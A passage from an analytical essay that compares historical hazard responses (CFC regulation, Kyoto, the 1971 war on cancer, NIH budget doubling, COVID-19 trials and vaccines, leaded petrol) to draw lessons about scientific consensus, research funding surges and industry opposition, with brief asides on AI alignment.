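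Ratifying Kyoto didn't guarantee much effort either. Canada ratified it, yet its emissions grew by 24 per cent between 1990 and 2003, compared with 13 per cent in the United States. Emissions in several eastern European countries were well below target, largely because their economies had collapsed after communism.

Fossil fuel companies worked hard to prevent limits on emissions. The Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, car and other companies formed in 1989, publicly questioned the science, although its advisers had told it in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that 63 to 83 per cent of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made from 1977 to 2003 had proved accurate. In 1998 a group that included the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan that defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens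 to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying Congress about climate change from 2000 to 2016. Fossil fuel, transport and utility companies outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one.

Industry also influenced beliefs about cost. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill. An industry-funded study put the total cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers that figure wildly inflated but says it was widely publicized. He treats perceived cost as the main reason the United States stayed out. The companies that opposed the treaty helped create that perception, so his comparison can't fully separate the effect of perceived cost from that of industry resistance.

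Even without a lobbying campaign, greenhouse gases would have been harder to control than CFCs. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, as Grundmann points out, whereas nearly every activity that uses energy has depended on fossil fuels. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) criticised Sunstein for giving too little weight to this difference and to the much wider range of measures that climate change requires. DuPont could also sell its old customers a new chemical at a higher price, while an oil company has no similar replacement for the oil it has yet to extract.

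More recent investment suggests that cost matters. The price of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and the International Energy Agency expected the world to invest about $2 trillion in clean energy in 2024, twice as much as in fossil fuels. Scientists had agreed on the cause of warming well before this surge, so new agreement does not explain it well. But prices fell partly because of earlier effort, especially German subsidies and Chinese investment in factories, and some governments had paid for that effort because they accepted the science.

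### Separating the three explanations

The history provides five decisions to compare:

| Decision | Agreement on the cause | Cheap to switch | Main producers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American spray cans, 1978 | Partial | Yes | Opposed | Ban |
| European spray cans, same period | Partial | Yes | Opposed | Mostly symbolic measures |
| Montreal, 1987 | Partial | Mostly | Americans in favour, Europeans reluctant | 50 per cent cut |
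| Revision of Montreal, 1990 | Strong for the ozone hole | Mostly | In favour | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Growing | No | Opposed | Weak limits, without the United States |

Switching was cheap in all three successes, but Europe's weak response shows that this was not enough. Producers' support was not essential either, at least where a product was as easy to replace as an aerosol propellant. It seems to have mattered more once the limits extended to refrigerators and other uses for which chemical companies had to invent the replacement. In two of the three successes, scientists did not fully agree on the cause.

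The earlier decisions affected the later ones, which limits what we can conclude from them. The American aerosol ban changed DuPont's interests, and the 1987 treaty gave companies a reason to develop the substitutes that made the 1990 revision possible. DuPont alone spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Falkner argues that companies' technical decisions did much to determine how quickly governments tightened the treaty. New evidence about the ozone hole arrived during the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the tightening was due to that evidence and how much to the companies' decisions.

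### Does telling people about the consensus help?

Scientific agreement might still matter by shaping public opinion. According to the "gateway belief model", people who learn that scientists agree about climate change become more convinced that it is real and caused by humans, then more worried, and then more willing to support action. If so, campaigns to make the science look unsettled would reduce public support even if officials knew that scientists agreed.

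Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Some of their 10,527 participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. These participants' estimates of the consensus became more accurate, shifting by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile.

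The effects on belief were much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the increase in worry was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The message did not directly increase support for public action. A longer version, which added that most climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better. The researchers concluded that the message was still useful for correcting beliefs, especially among people who had underestimated the consensus.

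In a separate experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) compared eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change, including a message about scientific consensus. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but by only 2.6 percentage points.

Both experiments measured responses shortly after a single message, so they can't show the effect of decades of clear or confusing news coverage. They also measured only public opinion. Evidence that changes a minister's mind, or a DuPont scientist's, may affect policy more than a small shift in public opinion does.

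### Did experts lead or follow?

Haas gives much of the credit for CFC regulation to an "epistemic community", here an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem and wanted regulation. They gathered evidence, explained it to governments and companies, and gained influence over some of the channels through which officials made decisions. In his view, their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, whose actions then changed the situation for other governments and firms. He drew on documents and more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya.

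The sociologist Grundmann has long disputed that scientific agreement drove the ozone treaty. In *Ozone and climate scientific consensus and leadership* (2006), he argued that governments adopted ambitious ozone rules under uncertainty but negotiated much more modest climate rules despite a large consensus. He studied media coverage and concluded that success depended on expectations and pressure from leading countries. In his later paper, he criticised the "linear model", in which knowledge flows naturally from scientists to policymakers.

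The dates support Grundmann on the 1987 treaty, but less so on the 1990 decision to end production, since by then scientists had largely settled the cause of the Antarctic hole. He also doesn't refute the main part of Haas's argument, because a determined group of experts can influence governments before all their colleagues agree. McFarland, who worked at DuPont and served on the 1988 panel, is a good example of what Haas describes. As soon as the panel's results were public, he recommended that the company curtail production.

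Haas's explanation fits climate change less well. Climate scientists have had a larger network and a permanent body to advise governments, yet for decades they achieved much less. Experts seem to have more influence when they can recommend something affordable, and when some powerful company or government gains by following their advice.

Grundmann explains the difference by calling ozone depletion a "tame" problem, with a clear solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, which societies can manage but never solve. This partly reflects hindsight, since CFCs probably did not look tame in 1975, when DuPont was warning about 200,000 jobs. But even then, the basic choice was clearly whether to regulate a small group of chemicals. For climate change, Grundmann lists twelve competing options, from carbon taxes and nuclear power to the abolition of capitalism or democracy.

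### Agreement about what?

Scientists may agree that a hazard is real and still disagree about its size, its cause or the remedy. Agreement that the hazard is real was enough to produce the Vienna Convention and the 1992 climate convention, neither of which set binding limits.

Governments made all the important decisions without scientific agreement on the size of the hazard. Estimates of ozone loss had fallen to a fraction of earlier ones before the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Uncertainty about size matters less when the remedy is cheap, because acting is worthwhile across most of the range. When the remedy is expensive, the case for action may depend on which end of the range is correct. Disagreement among AI researchers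 about the scale of the danger would therefore be a greater obstacle to costly measures than to cheap ones.

Governments need some understanding of a hazard's cause to target their effort well. If the ozone hole had been entirely natural, cutting CFCs would not have closed it. But governments needed only good reason to suspect CFCs before making a cheap first cut. Firmer evidence mattered more when they considered giving up CFCs altogether.

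Agreement on the remedy seems to have been the most useful kind. Negotiators fought over how quickly to reduce CFCs, but hardly anyone doubted that reducing them was the way to protect the ozone layer. Climate scientists also agreed that emissions must fall, but this left open who should cut them, how, and at whose expense. Scientists could inform those choices but had no special authority to make them.

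Two hazards are too few to establish a general rule, and in the ozone case the early suspicion turned out to be correct. Governments that act before the evidence is complete will sometimes be wrong. In 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that did not occur.

People may also agree on a remedy and overlook its side effects. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs still damaged the ozone layer, though much less. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that one of them might prove unacceptable, but according to Falkner, officials and companies were keen to get replacements on the market and largely ignored such warnings. Another group of replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, did not damage the ozone layer but became a growing source of global warming, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce them as well. The treaty still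 greatly helped the climate, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 it would have reduced greenhouse emissions by five to six times as much as the Kyoto Protocol's first target.

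## What happens when attention arrives before a fix exists?

Before governments agreed to limit CFCs, DuPont had already studied substitutes, so its chemists knew which compounds to go back to. Many hazards attract public attention before anyone has studied possible remedies. The money and effort that attention brings must then go toward finding a remedy as well as using it.

What money can achieve depends on how much specialists already know. If there is a proven fix, they lack only funding or legal authority. For example, doctors could already test newborns for sickle cell anaemia and only had to reach the babies they were missing. If specialists know only part of the answer, they have a plausible remedy and know which experiments would complete it or rule it out. Vaccine researchers were in that position when COVID-19 appeared. If there is no known route to a fix, specialists can't say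 which experiments would lead to one, usually because they don't understand how the harm happens. Most cancer research was at that stage in 1971, and AI alignment, the unsolved problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, may be there now.

It is hard to tell at the time which description applies, and people who want funding have a reason to say that a cure is close.

### The war on cancer

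In December 1969 a committee of campaigners placed a full-page advertisement in the New York Times telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. Their leading figure was Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. The next year the Senate set up a panel of consultants, half of whom were not scientists.

*Cancer Crusade*, Richard Rettig's 1977 history of the campaign, examines how this obscure panel came to set national policy. The panel met mostly in private, and few journalists covered the hearing where it reported to a committee chairman who had just lost his seat. Yet in his January 1971 State of the Union message, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for cancer research. According to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *War On Cancer*, he called for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon".

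Kingdon's policy windows help explain the speed. They close too soon for new research, so politicians choose among existing proposals. The panel had a plan with budget figures and an organisation chart modelled partly on NASA. Nixon also had to consider that Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in 1972, had taken up the plan.

The campaign to cure cancer had a plan in 1971, but biologists did not know what turned a healthy cell into a cancerous one. By contrast, when President Kennedy promised a moon landing in 1961, engineers already understood gravity and had put a man in orbit. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman compared the cancer campaign to attempting a moon landing without Newton's laws. Many leading scientists opposed it for fear that it would draw attention from other research, according to *Mission Possible?*, a 50-year retrospective by the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan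 Kettering.

Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. According to the National Cancer Institute, the government agency that received most of the money, he promised that Congress would provide "whatever is necessary, for the conquest of cancer". The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, reported that the institute's budget had already begun to climb, from $181 million to $378 million in three years. In 1974 the institute received $589 million. By August 1975 an NBC reporter was telling viewers that there was "little tangible to show" for the spending. Retro Report later included the broadcast in a documentary.

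That verdict was too early and too sweeping. Some cancers already had partly successful treatments, and the money helped doctors test better ones. In the mid-1970s, for example, trials of the drug cisplatin began to turn advanced testicular cancer from a usually fatal disease into a usually curable one. But the campaign had led people to expect a general cure, and that did not arrive. The age-adjusted American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke.

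Smoking was the part of the problem with a known remedy. In November 1973 the institute's advisory board passed a resolution calling cigarettes a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer, and asked for suitable publicity. Four months later the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution, according to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*. The government was neglecting a known cause of cancer while the surge paid for research into causes that nobody understood.

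### The hunt for a cancer virus

The most ambitious part of the research rested on the idea that a virus caused human cancer. In 1911 Peyton Rous, a pathologist in New York, showed that fluid from a chicken's tumour could cause the same tumour in another chicken, even after he filtered out anything as large as a bacterium. Other researchers later found tumour viruses in mice and cats. If a virus also caused cancer in people, a vaccine might prevent it, as vaccines had prevented polio.

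In 1964, after clusters of childhood leukaemia had frightened several towns, the NCI began a programme to find the virus. The 1971 Act gave it more money and authority. Over 15 years the institute spent more than $6.5 billion on the search, in 2017 dollars, according to *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*, an MIT News article about a book by the historian Robin Scheffler. This was more than the Human Genome Project later cost.

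Scheffler searched medical journals and congressional testimony for a discovery that had justified so much spending and could not find one. He told the Cancer History Project that researchers had not agreed that human cancer viruses existed when the virus programme started. Its managers borrowed methods from the Defense Department and NASA for breaking a large project into steps and scheduling them. These methods work for a rocket because its builders know what the parts are, but the programme's managers were scheduling the development of a vaccine against a virus that nobody had found.

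In 1974 a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder reviewed the programme. According to The Cancer Letter's report of its findings, contractors had until recently sat on the committees that judged their own contracts, and the NCI had renewed those contracts almost automatically. In 1972 the programme spent $42 million on 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each, while the institute's other virus research received $7 million through 100 grants. Zinder's committee said the programme's targets had become "fuzzy" as its funds grew, so it now seemed to exist for its own sake.

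The committee still wanted the search to continue. It thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that the total spending was reasonable. It recommended opening the money to competition and keeping the programme's supply of standard viruses, cells and chemicals, which it wanted the NCI to offer to outside scientists as well.

The belief about viruses was partly right. MIT News reports that viruses cause about one in six cancers, although a 2020 estimate was lower, at 13 per cent, even though it also counted bacteria and parasites. Vaccines now prevent many of the cancers caused by hepatitis B and human papillomavirus. But neither is a retrovirus, the type the American programme had concentrated on, and much of the crucial work on them happened elsewhere.

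### What the search left behind

Retroviruses store their genes as RNA and use an enzyme called reverse transcriptase to copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect. Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered the enzyme independently in 1970. Researchers could then detect a retrovirus they could not see by testing samples of infected cells for the enzyme.

Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI spent the 1970s looking for a retrovirus in people with leukaemia. It developed a more sensitive test for the enzyme and, in the mid-1970s, identified interleukin-2, which keeps human white blood cells called T cells growing in the laboratory. Few colleagues encouraged the search, because several groups had announced human retroviruses that proved to be contamination from animals. According to *The Assembly of HTLV-1*, most researchers had concluded that human retroviruses did not exist. Gallo's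 group nevertheless found one, HTLV-1, and described it in 1980. It causes a rare leukaemia, so the institute had at last found a human cancer virus, two years after the programme ended.

Doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981. The disease destroyed T cells, which researchers now knew how to grow. In 1983 scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris grew cells from a patient's lymph node and detected reverse transcriptase, the sign of a new retrovirus. In 1984 Gallo's group helped establish that this virus, now called HIV, caused AIDS, and American blood banks had a test for it the next year. Erik De Clercq recalls in *On the Verge of the 3000th Publication* that suramin, a failed cancer drug, was the first drug doctors tried against HIV.

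The search also changed cancer research. Robert Huebner and George Todaro, who worked on the NCI's programme, proposed in 1969 that animals carry genes from ancient viruses and that these can cause cancer when switched on. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) links this idea to the institute's planning for a vaccine. When Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and colleagues tested it, they found in 1976 that a cancer gene in Rous's chicken virus had originally come from the chicken. Normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer if they mutate. Drugs that block the products of such genes now treat several cancers, including a form of leukaemia that used to kill most patients within a few years.

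So the money was not entirely wasted, but these later benefits don't prove that it was well spent. Open grants for virology might have produced the same tools sooner and for less, as Zinder's criticism of the contracts suggests. Nobody in 1971 could have foreseen AIDS, and if the next epidemic had come from a different kind of virus, the test for reverse transcriptase would not have helped find it.

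The kind of work the programme funded matters more for judging other failed searches. Its methods, cell cultures and trained virologists remained useful after the original idea failed. A contract to develop a vaccine against one supposed virus would have left much less behind. When nobody knows how to fix a problem, it therefore makes sense to favour work that would still have some value if the leading theory were wrong.

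### Why money cannot quickly buy research

A government can double a research budget in a single vote, but training a scientist takes about a decade. Until new scientists are trained, the extra money has to go to existing researchers, who may become more expensive, or to people who know less about the subject.

Congress tested the effects of rapid growth between 1998 and 2003, when it roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from $14 billion to $27 billion. Budgets then stagnated, and inflation was expected to take the NIH's real spending more than 13 per cent below its 2004 peak by 2009. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined the consequences. Adding together their figures for new and experienced applicants gives these totals for the agency's main research grants:

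| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants awarded | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Share successful | 31% | 30% | 21% |

The NIH awarded fewer of these grants in 2006 than before the doubling, and far more people were competing for them. Laboratories had hired junior researchers during the boom, and many of them finished their training just as the money stopped growing.

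Freeman and Van Reenen use a model to explain the problem, in which the cost of disruption rises faster than the rate of growth. If that cost rises with the square of the number of laboratories a university opens in a year, opening five at once costs 25 units, while opening one a year for five years costs only five in total. The university gets five laboratories either way, but gradual growth leaves more money for research.

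They found no clear sign that the doubling had raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. But nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. There is better evidence that the doubling harmed young researchers' careers than there is about the value of the science it funded.

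Gradual growth also has a drawback that the model leaves out. If a pandemic is killing thousands of people a day, a fast and wasteful response may save more lives than an efficient one that takes ten years. The case for going slowly is stronger for long-term problems such as cancer, where a few years of steady growth would have done less harm than a boom and a crash.

Redirecting existing scientists is an alternative to training new ones, but it can take much more funding. The NIH sometimes tries it by setting money aside for a neglected topic and inviting applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He compared the text of each invitation with each scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied. Getting scientists to move to a topic one standard deviation less similar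 to their earlier work, which is not a large shift, took a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the paper estimated the cost at an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

Myers illustrates how small such a shift is with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A typical next project might be a monkey vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, and a closer one would be a monkey vaccine against dengue. Choosing the first over the second is a change of about one standard deviation. Both projects are virus vaccines in the same animal, yet the scientist values the difference as much as a fourfold change in funding. Getting scientists to move from another field altogether would presumably cost much more.

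Myers also found that the scientists who applied for targeted money tended to be more productive, which could more than make up for the added expense. His estimates come from ordinary years, though, and scientists may switch topics for less money when a disaster makes the new topic feel urgent.

In 2020, researchers from almost every field began to write about COVID-19. *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, measured what happens when researchers move to new topics. They analysed more than 20 million papers and more than a million patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its authors had cited in recent work, on a scale from 0 for the same mix to 1 for no overlap. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with about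 2 per cent of those furthest from it.

The penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared among COVID-19 papers, even though these were cited unusually often overall. This pattern suggests that when the number of people working on a hazard rises rapidly, the amount of useful work rises less than the number of people does. However, citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness, and a newcomer's modest paper on a pandemic might do more good than an excellent one on a familiar topic.

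### Thousands of trials, few answers

Doctors had partial knowledge of how to treat COVID-19. They had dozens of existing drugs that might help, and they knew how to test them, by assigning patients at random to a drug or to usual care and comparing deaths. Researchers registered thousands of trials within a year. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock (2021), of the FDA, found in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* that only about 5 per cent of the trial arms, the groups of patients receiving a particular treatment, were both randomised and large enough to give a usable answer.

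Most trials were far too small. The 251 randomised trials in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* had a median of 101 participants. If 25 per cent of patients die under usual care and a drug lowers this to 20 per cent, a trial with 50 patients in each group would expect 12 or 13 deaths under usual care and 10 with the drug, a gap that chance often produces. Researchers would need about 2,200 patients in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. Combining small trials helps less than it might, because they often use different doses and measure different outcomes.

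Each hospital had a reason to start its own trial, because a trial gave its doctors something to offer patients and its researchers something to publish. But these trials enrolled patients who could have joined a larger one, and many tested the same drugs. By May 2021, registries listed 418 studies of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that politicians had promoted, although some had started before anyone knew whether it worked.

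Britain's RECOVERY trial had answered that question by June 2020. Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford designed it so that overworked staff could take part. Doctors entered a few details on a website, which assigned the patient to a treatment, and the researchers followed most patients through existing health records. The trial enrolled its first patient nine days after they drafted the protocol and eventually ran in more than 170 hospitals. Its first results on two widely available drugs were:

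| | Deaths within 28 days, with drug | Deaths within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on ventilators | 29.3% | 41.4% |

The comparison for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, included 6,425 people. A trial of 101 would almost certainly have been too small to detect the drug's overall effect. Hospitals around the world adopted dexamethasone within weeks, and England's health service estimated in March 2021 that it had saved about a million lives worldwide. That figure is an extrapolation from the trial, but it would have to be many times too high to change the conclusion that one large trial achieved more than hundreds of small ones.

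RECOVERY's speed depended on a research network that already employed nurses to recruit patients in hospitals nationwide. Britain's chief medical officers also asked doctors to enrol patients in a few national trials instead of starting their own trials. Another trial, REMAP-CAP, had been recruiting pneumonia patients since 2016 under a plan that included a procedure for pandemics. It switched to COVID-19 and soon found another useful class of drugs.

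### Why the vaccines came so quickly

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer with a vaccine 66 days later, and Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech that December.

Most of the difficult science behind the Covid-19 vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer was done years before the pandemic. A coronavirus enters cells using its spike protein, which changes shape in the process. Antibodies work best against the original shape, but a spike made in the laboratory tends to collapse into the later one. In 2017, Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and colleagues published a solution for MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. They replaced two of the protein's amino acids with stiffer ones that kept it in its original shape. Moderna and Pfizer used the same two changes.

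Both vaccines use messenger RNA to deliver the instructions for making the spike. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 that altering one component of RNA prevents the inflammation that RNA would otherwise cause. Companies had spent years developing the fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells, and BioNTech had been working mainly on cancer treatments. To test Moderna's vaccine on 30,000 people, the NIH combined existing trial networks, several of which had been set up to study HIV.

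Money made a great difference once these pieces existed. The American government committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying vaccines, which let companies build factories before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The government risked losing the cost of a factory if a vaccine failed, but people would get a successful vaccine months earlier. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

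Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s with generous funding and experienced trial networks, but no large trial has produced one good enough to use. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the cells it infects, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to make people produce antibodies against its many variants. The coronavirus was a much easier target, so the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines is weak evidence of how fast a surge of effort can solve a problem when the central idea is missing.

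### Preparing for a surge

Trial networks have the strongest evidence in their favour. RECOVERY and the hundreds of small trials studied the same disease in the same months and could test many of the same drugs, so neither money nor scientific knowledge explains most of the difference in what researchers learned from them. Britain also had a single health service and, in the spring of 2020, a great many patients, but these advantages would have helped little if each hospital had run its own trial.

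Earlier research did more than trial networks to make the vaccines possible, since a network can only test a candidate that somebody has designed. The value of such research is hard to predict. Graham and McLellan could not know that a coronavirus would cause the next pandemic, so it is reasonable to fund work on several families of viruses. Trained people probably matter as much as earlier research, because scientists are hard to redirect and produce weaker results when they move far from their previous work, but no study has compared two surges that differed only in their supply of specialists.

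A ready proposal is much less valuable if nobody has tested it. The cancer panel's plan was ready in 1971, which helped it win. Before the budget tripled, a pilot programme might have revealed the problem with scheduling the search for an unknown virus. When nobody knows how to fix a hazard, funders can prepare by supporting several competing approaches on a small scale and agreeing in advance what result would justify spending more on each.

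All of this costs money in years when few people are thinking about the hazard. Britain's network survived those years because doctors used it constantly. It grew out of a cancer trials network that the government set up in 2001, and the nurses who enrolled patients in RECOVERY had spent the previous years recruiting for studies of cancer, strokes and other common illnesses.

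## When does industry opposition block or bend the effort?

British taxpayers paid for the research network that made the RECOVERY trial possible. But when a hazard comes from a profitable product, the companies that sell it may pay for most of the research and also fight the remedy. They sometimes win even after the danger has been front-page news.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson looked for the explanation in who pays for a policy and who gains from it. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test "capture" theory, which holds that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, an online guide to the book that resulted. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics:

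| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread | Widely spread | Majoritarian | Social Security pensions |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | Labour law, with unions against employers |
| Concentrated | Widely spread | Client | Old limits on airline competition, which kept fares high |
| Widely spread | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial | Car safety rules |

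Most pollution rules belong in the last row. The usual reasoning, as the political scientist R. Shep Melnick describes it, is that each citizen gains only a little from cleaner air, while the costs fall heavily on a fairly small number of companies. Such a rule needs an entrepreneur who can make voters care. In 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate committee because his company had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a critic of unsafe cars. Congress passed a car safety law within months.

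The scheme is more useful for classifying cases than for predicting their outcomes. DeLong, in *Models of Regulation*, called the book "a bit shapeless", partly because its nine authors each described a separate programme. The politics also depends on who people think will bear the costs. A company can change the politics by persuading drivers that they will pay, rather than its shareholders.

### Quiet politics

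In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that business has more influence over policy when voters pay little attention. Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in several rich countries and found that managers usually got the ones they wanted because few voters cared. When an issue is obscure, officials depend on lobbyists for expertise, and journalists tend to repeat what companies tell them. Once the public starts paying attention, politicians worry about votes, and expertise counts for less.

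One step in this argument is that news about corporate wrongdoing makes voters want regulation. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested this claim in 2020 in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. In the main experiment, 17,474 people each read one short article. Some articles described a real scandal at a large bank, and the control article was about an ordinary company such as a supermarket chain. Everyone then judged six statements, such as that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail.

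All five versions of the scandal story increased support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. The effect was clear in four countries but not in Switzerland or Britain. In a repeat test with different scandals, the average effect fell to 0.06 points and was clear only in Australia, France and Britain. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, anger accounted for at least part of the effect.

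These changes are small and were measured just after people had read a single article. They support the claim that scandals shift opinion, but they don't show that the shift defeats lobbyists. To argue that it does, Culpepper and his colleagues rely on cases such as the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which tightened American financial regulation. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, Culpepper and Lee argue that congressional hearings made the investment bank Goldman Sachs the face of the financial crisis. Republicans dropped their filibuster soon afterwards.

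The Act left regulators to write several hundred detailed rules, and banks could lobby over them after most voters had stopped watching. Some scandals don't even lead to a law. A review in Prospect of Culpepper and Lee's later book gives the example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Republicans and Democrats never agreed on what the scandal meant, so it led to little regulation.

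### The deaths at Bayway

Leaded petrol is a harder test of the argument, because the industry won despite intense public alarm. In 1921 chemists at GM found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which allowed more powerful designs. Treating a gallon of petrol cost a penny. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Thomas Midgley, who led the work, expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year. Sales began in February 1923, and the next year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to run the business.

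Scientists had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger in December 1922, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes. The historians Rosner and Markowitz traced the contract through the archives in *A 'Gift of God'?*. In 1923 GM asked the bureau not to issue progress reports to the press. By June 1924 the company could comment on manuscripts before publication. That August Ethyl asked for the right to approve them, and the bureau agreed.

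In 1924, 49 men worked with tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. In the last week of October, five of them died and 35 others fell ill, with symptoms including tremors and hallucinations. New York newspapers ran the story day after day and called the substance "looney gas". Reporters soon learned of deaths at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline.

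The Bureau of Mines published its findings just after the fifth death and reported no danger to the public. Its critics pointed out that the researchers had ventilated the animals' cages well and kept lead dust from building up the way it would in a street. In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Frank Howard of Ethyl described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" and argued that a possible hazard was not enough reason for the country to give it up. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before they sold it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed.

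Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists. They examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and reported after seven months that they saw "no good grounds" for a ban. None of the drivers had used leaded petrol for more than about two years, and the committee tested no children. The committee warned that wider use might prove dangerous and urged Congress to pay for further research, but Congress never did.

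Culpepper's account fits the second half of this story. The companies lost ground while the deaths were in the news and regained it after the decision passed to a small committee. But lobbying was only part of the reason they regained it. The victims had handled concentrated lead in a factory, so their deaths showed a need for safer factories but gave little evidence about exhaust fumes. Most public health specialists at the conference thought a ban needed firmer proof, and nobody then knew how to detect slow poisoning in the general population.

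Ethyl's claim that it had no alternative was false. Kovarik found that Midgley wrote in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking, and that he privately called alcohol "the fuel of the future". But Ethyl could truthfully have claimed that lead was the cheapest remedy, since a few grams were enough for a gallon, whereas an alcohol blend needed 10 to 20 per cent alcohol.

### Forty years of company research

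Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, took over the research that the committee had wanted the government to do. He argued that people had always absorbed some lead, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, a figure doctors used for decades.

Kehoe had found lead in nearly everyone he tested, including people who lived far from traffic, and took this to be natural. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that the people Kehoe regarded as normal were contaminated. Patterson had needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, and found that lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair was getting into his samples. After learning to keep it out, he estimated that the northern atmosphere held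 about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding, according to Kovarik, and oil executives on his university's board pressed for his dismissal. Later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediment supported him.

Patterson had shown how much lead people were absorbing, but not what it did to them at ordinary levels. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, collected baby teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in Massachusetts. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with high lead levels scored about four points lower on IQ tests than children with low levels, after allowing for differences such as social class. The children with high levels also did worse in class, though none had obvious symptoms.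 Researchers who had worked for the lead industry accused Needleman of misconduct, but formal inquiries cleared him.

### How leaded petrol ended

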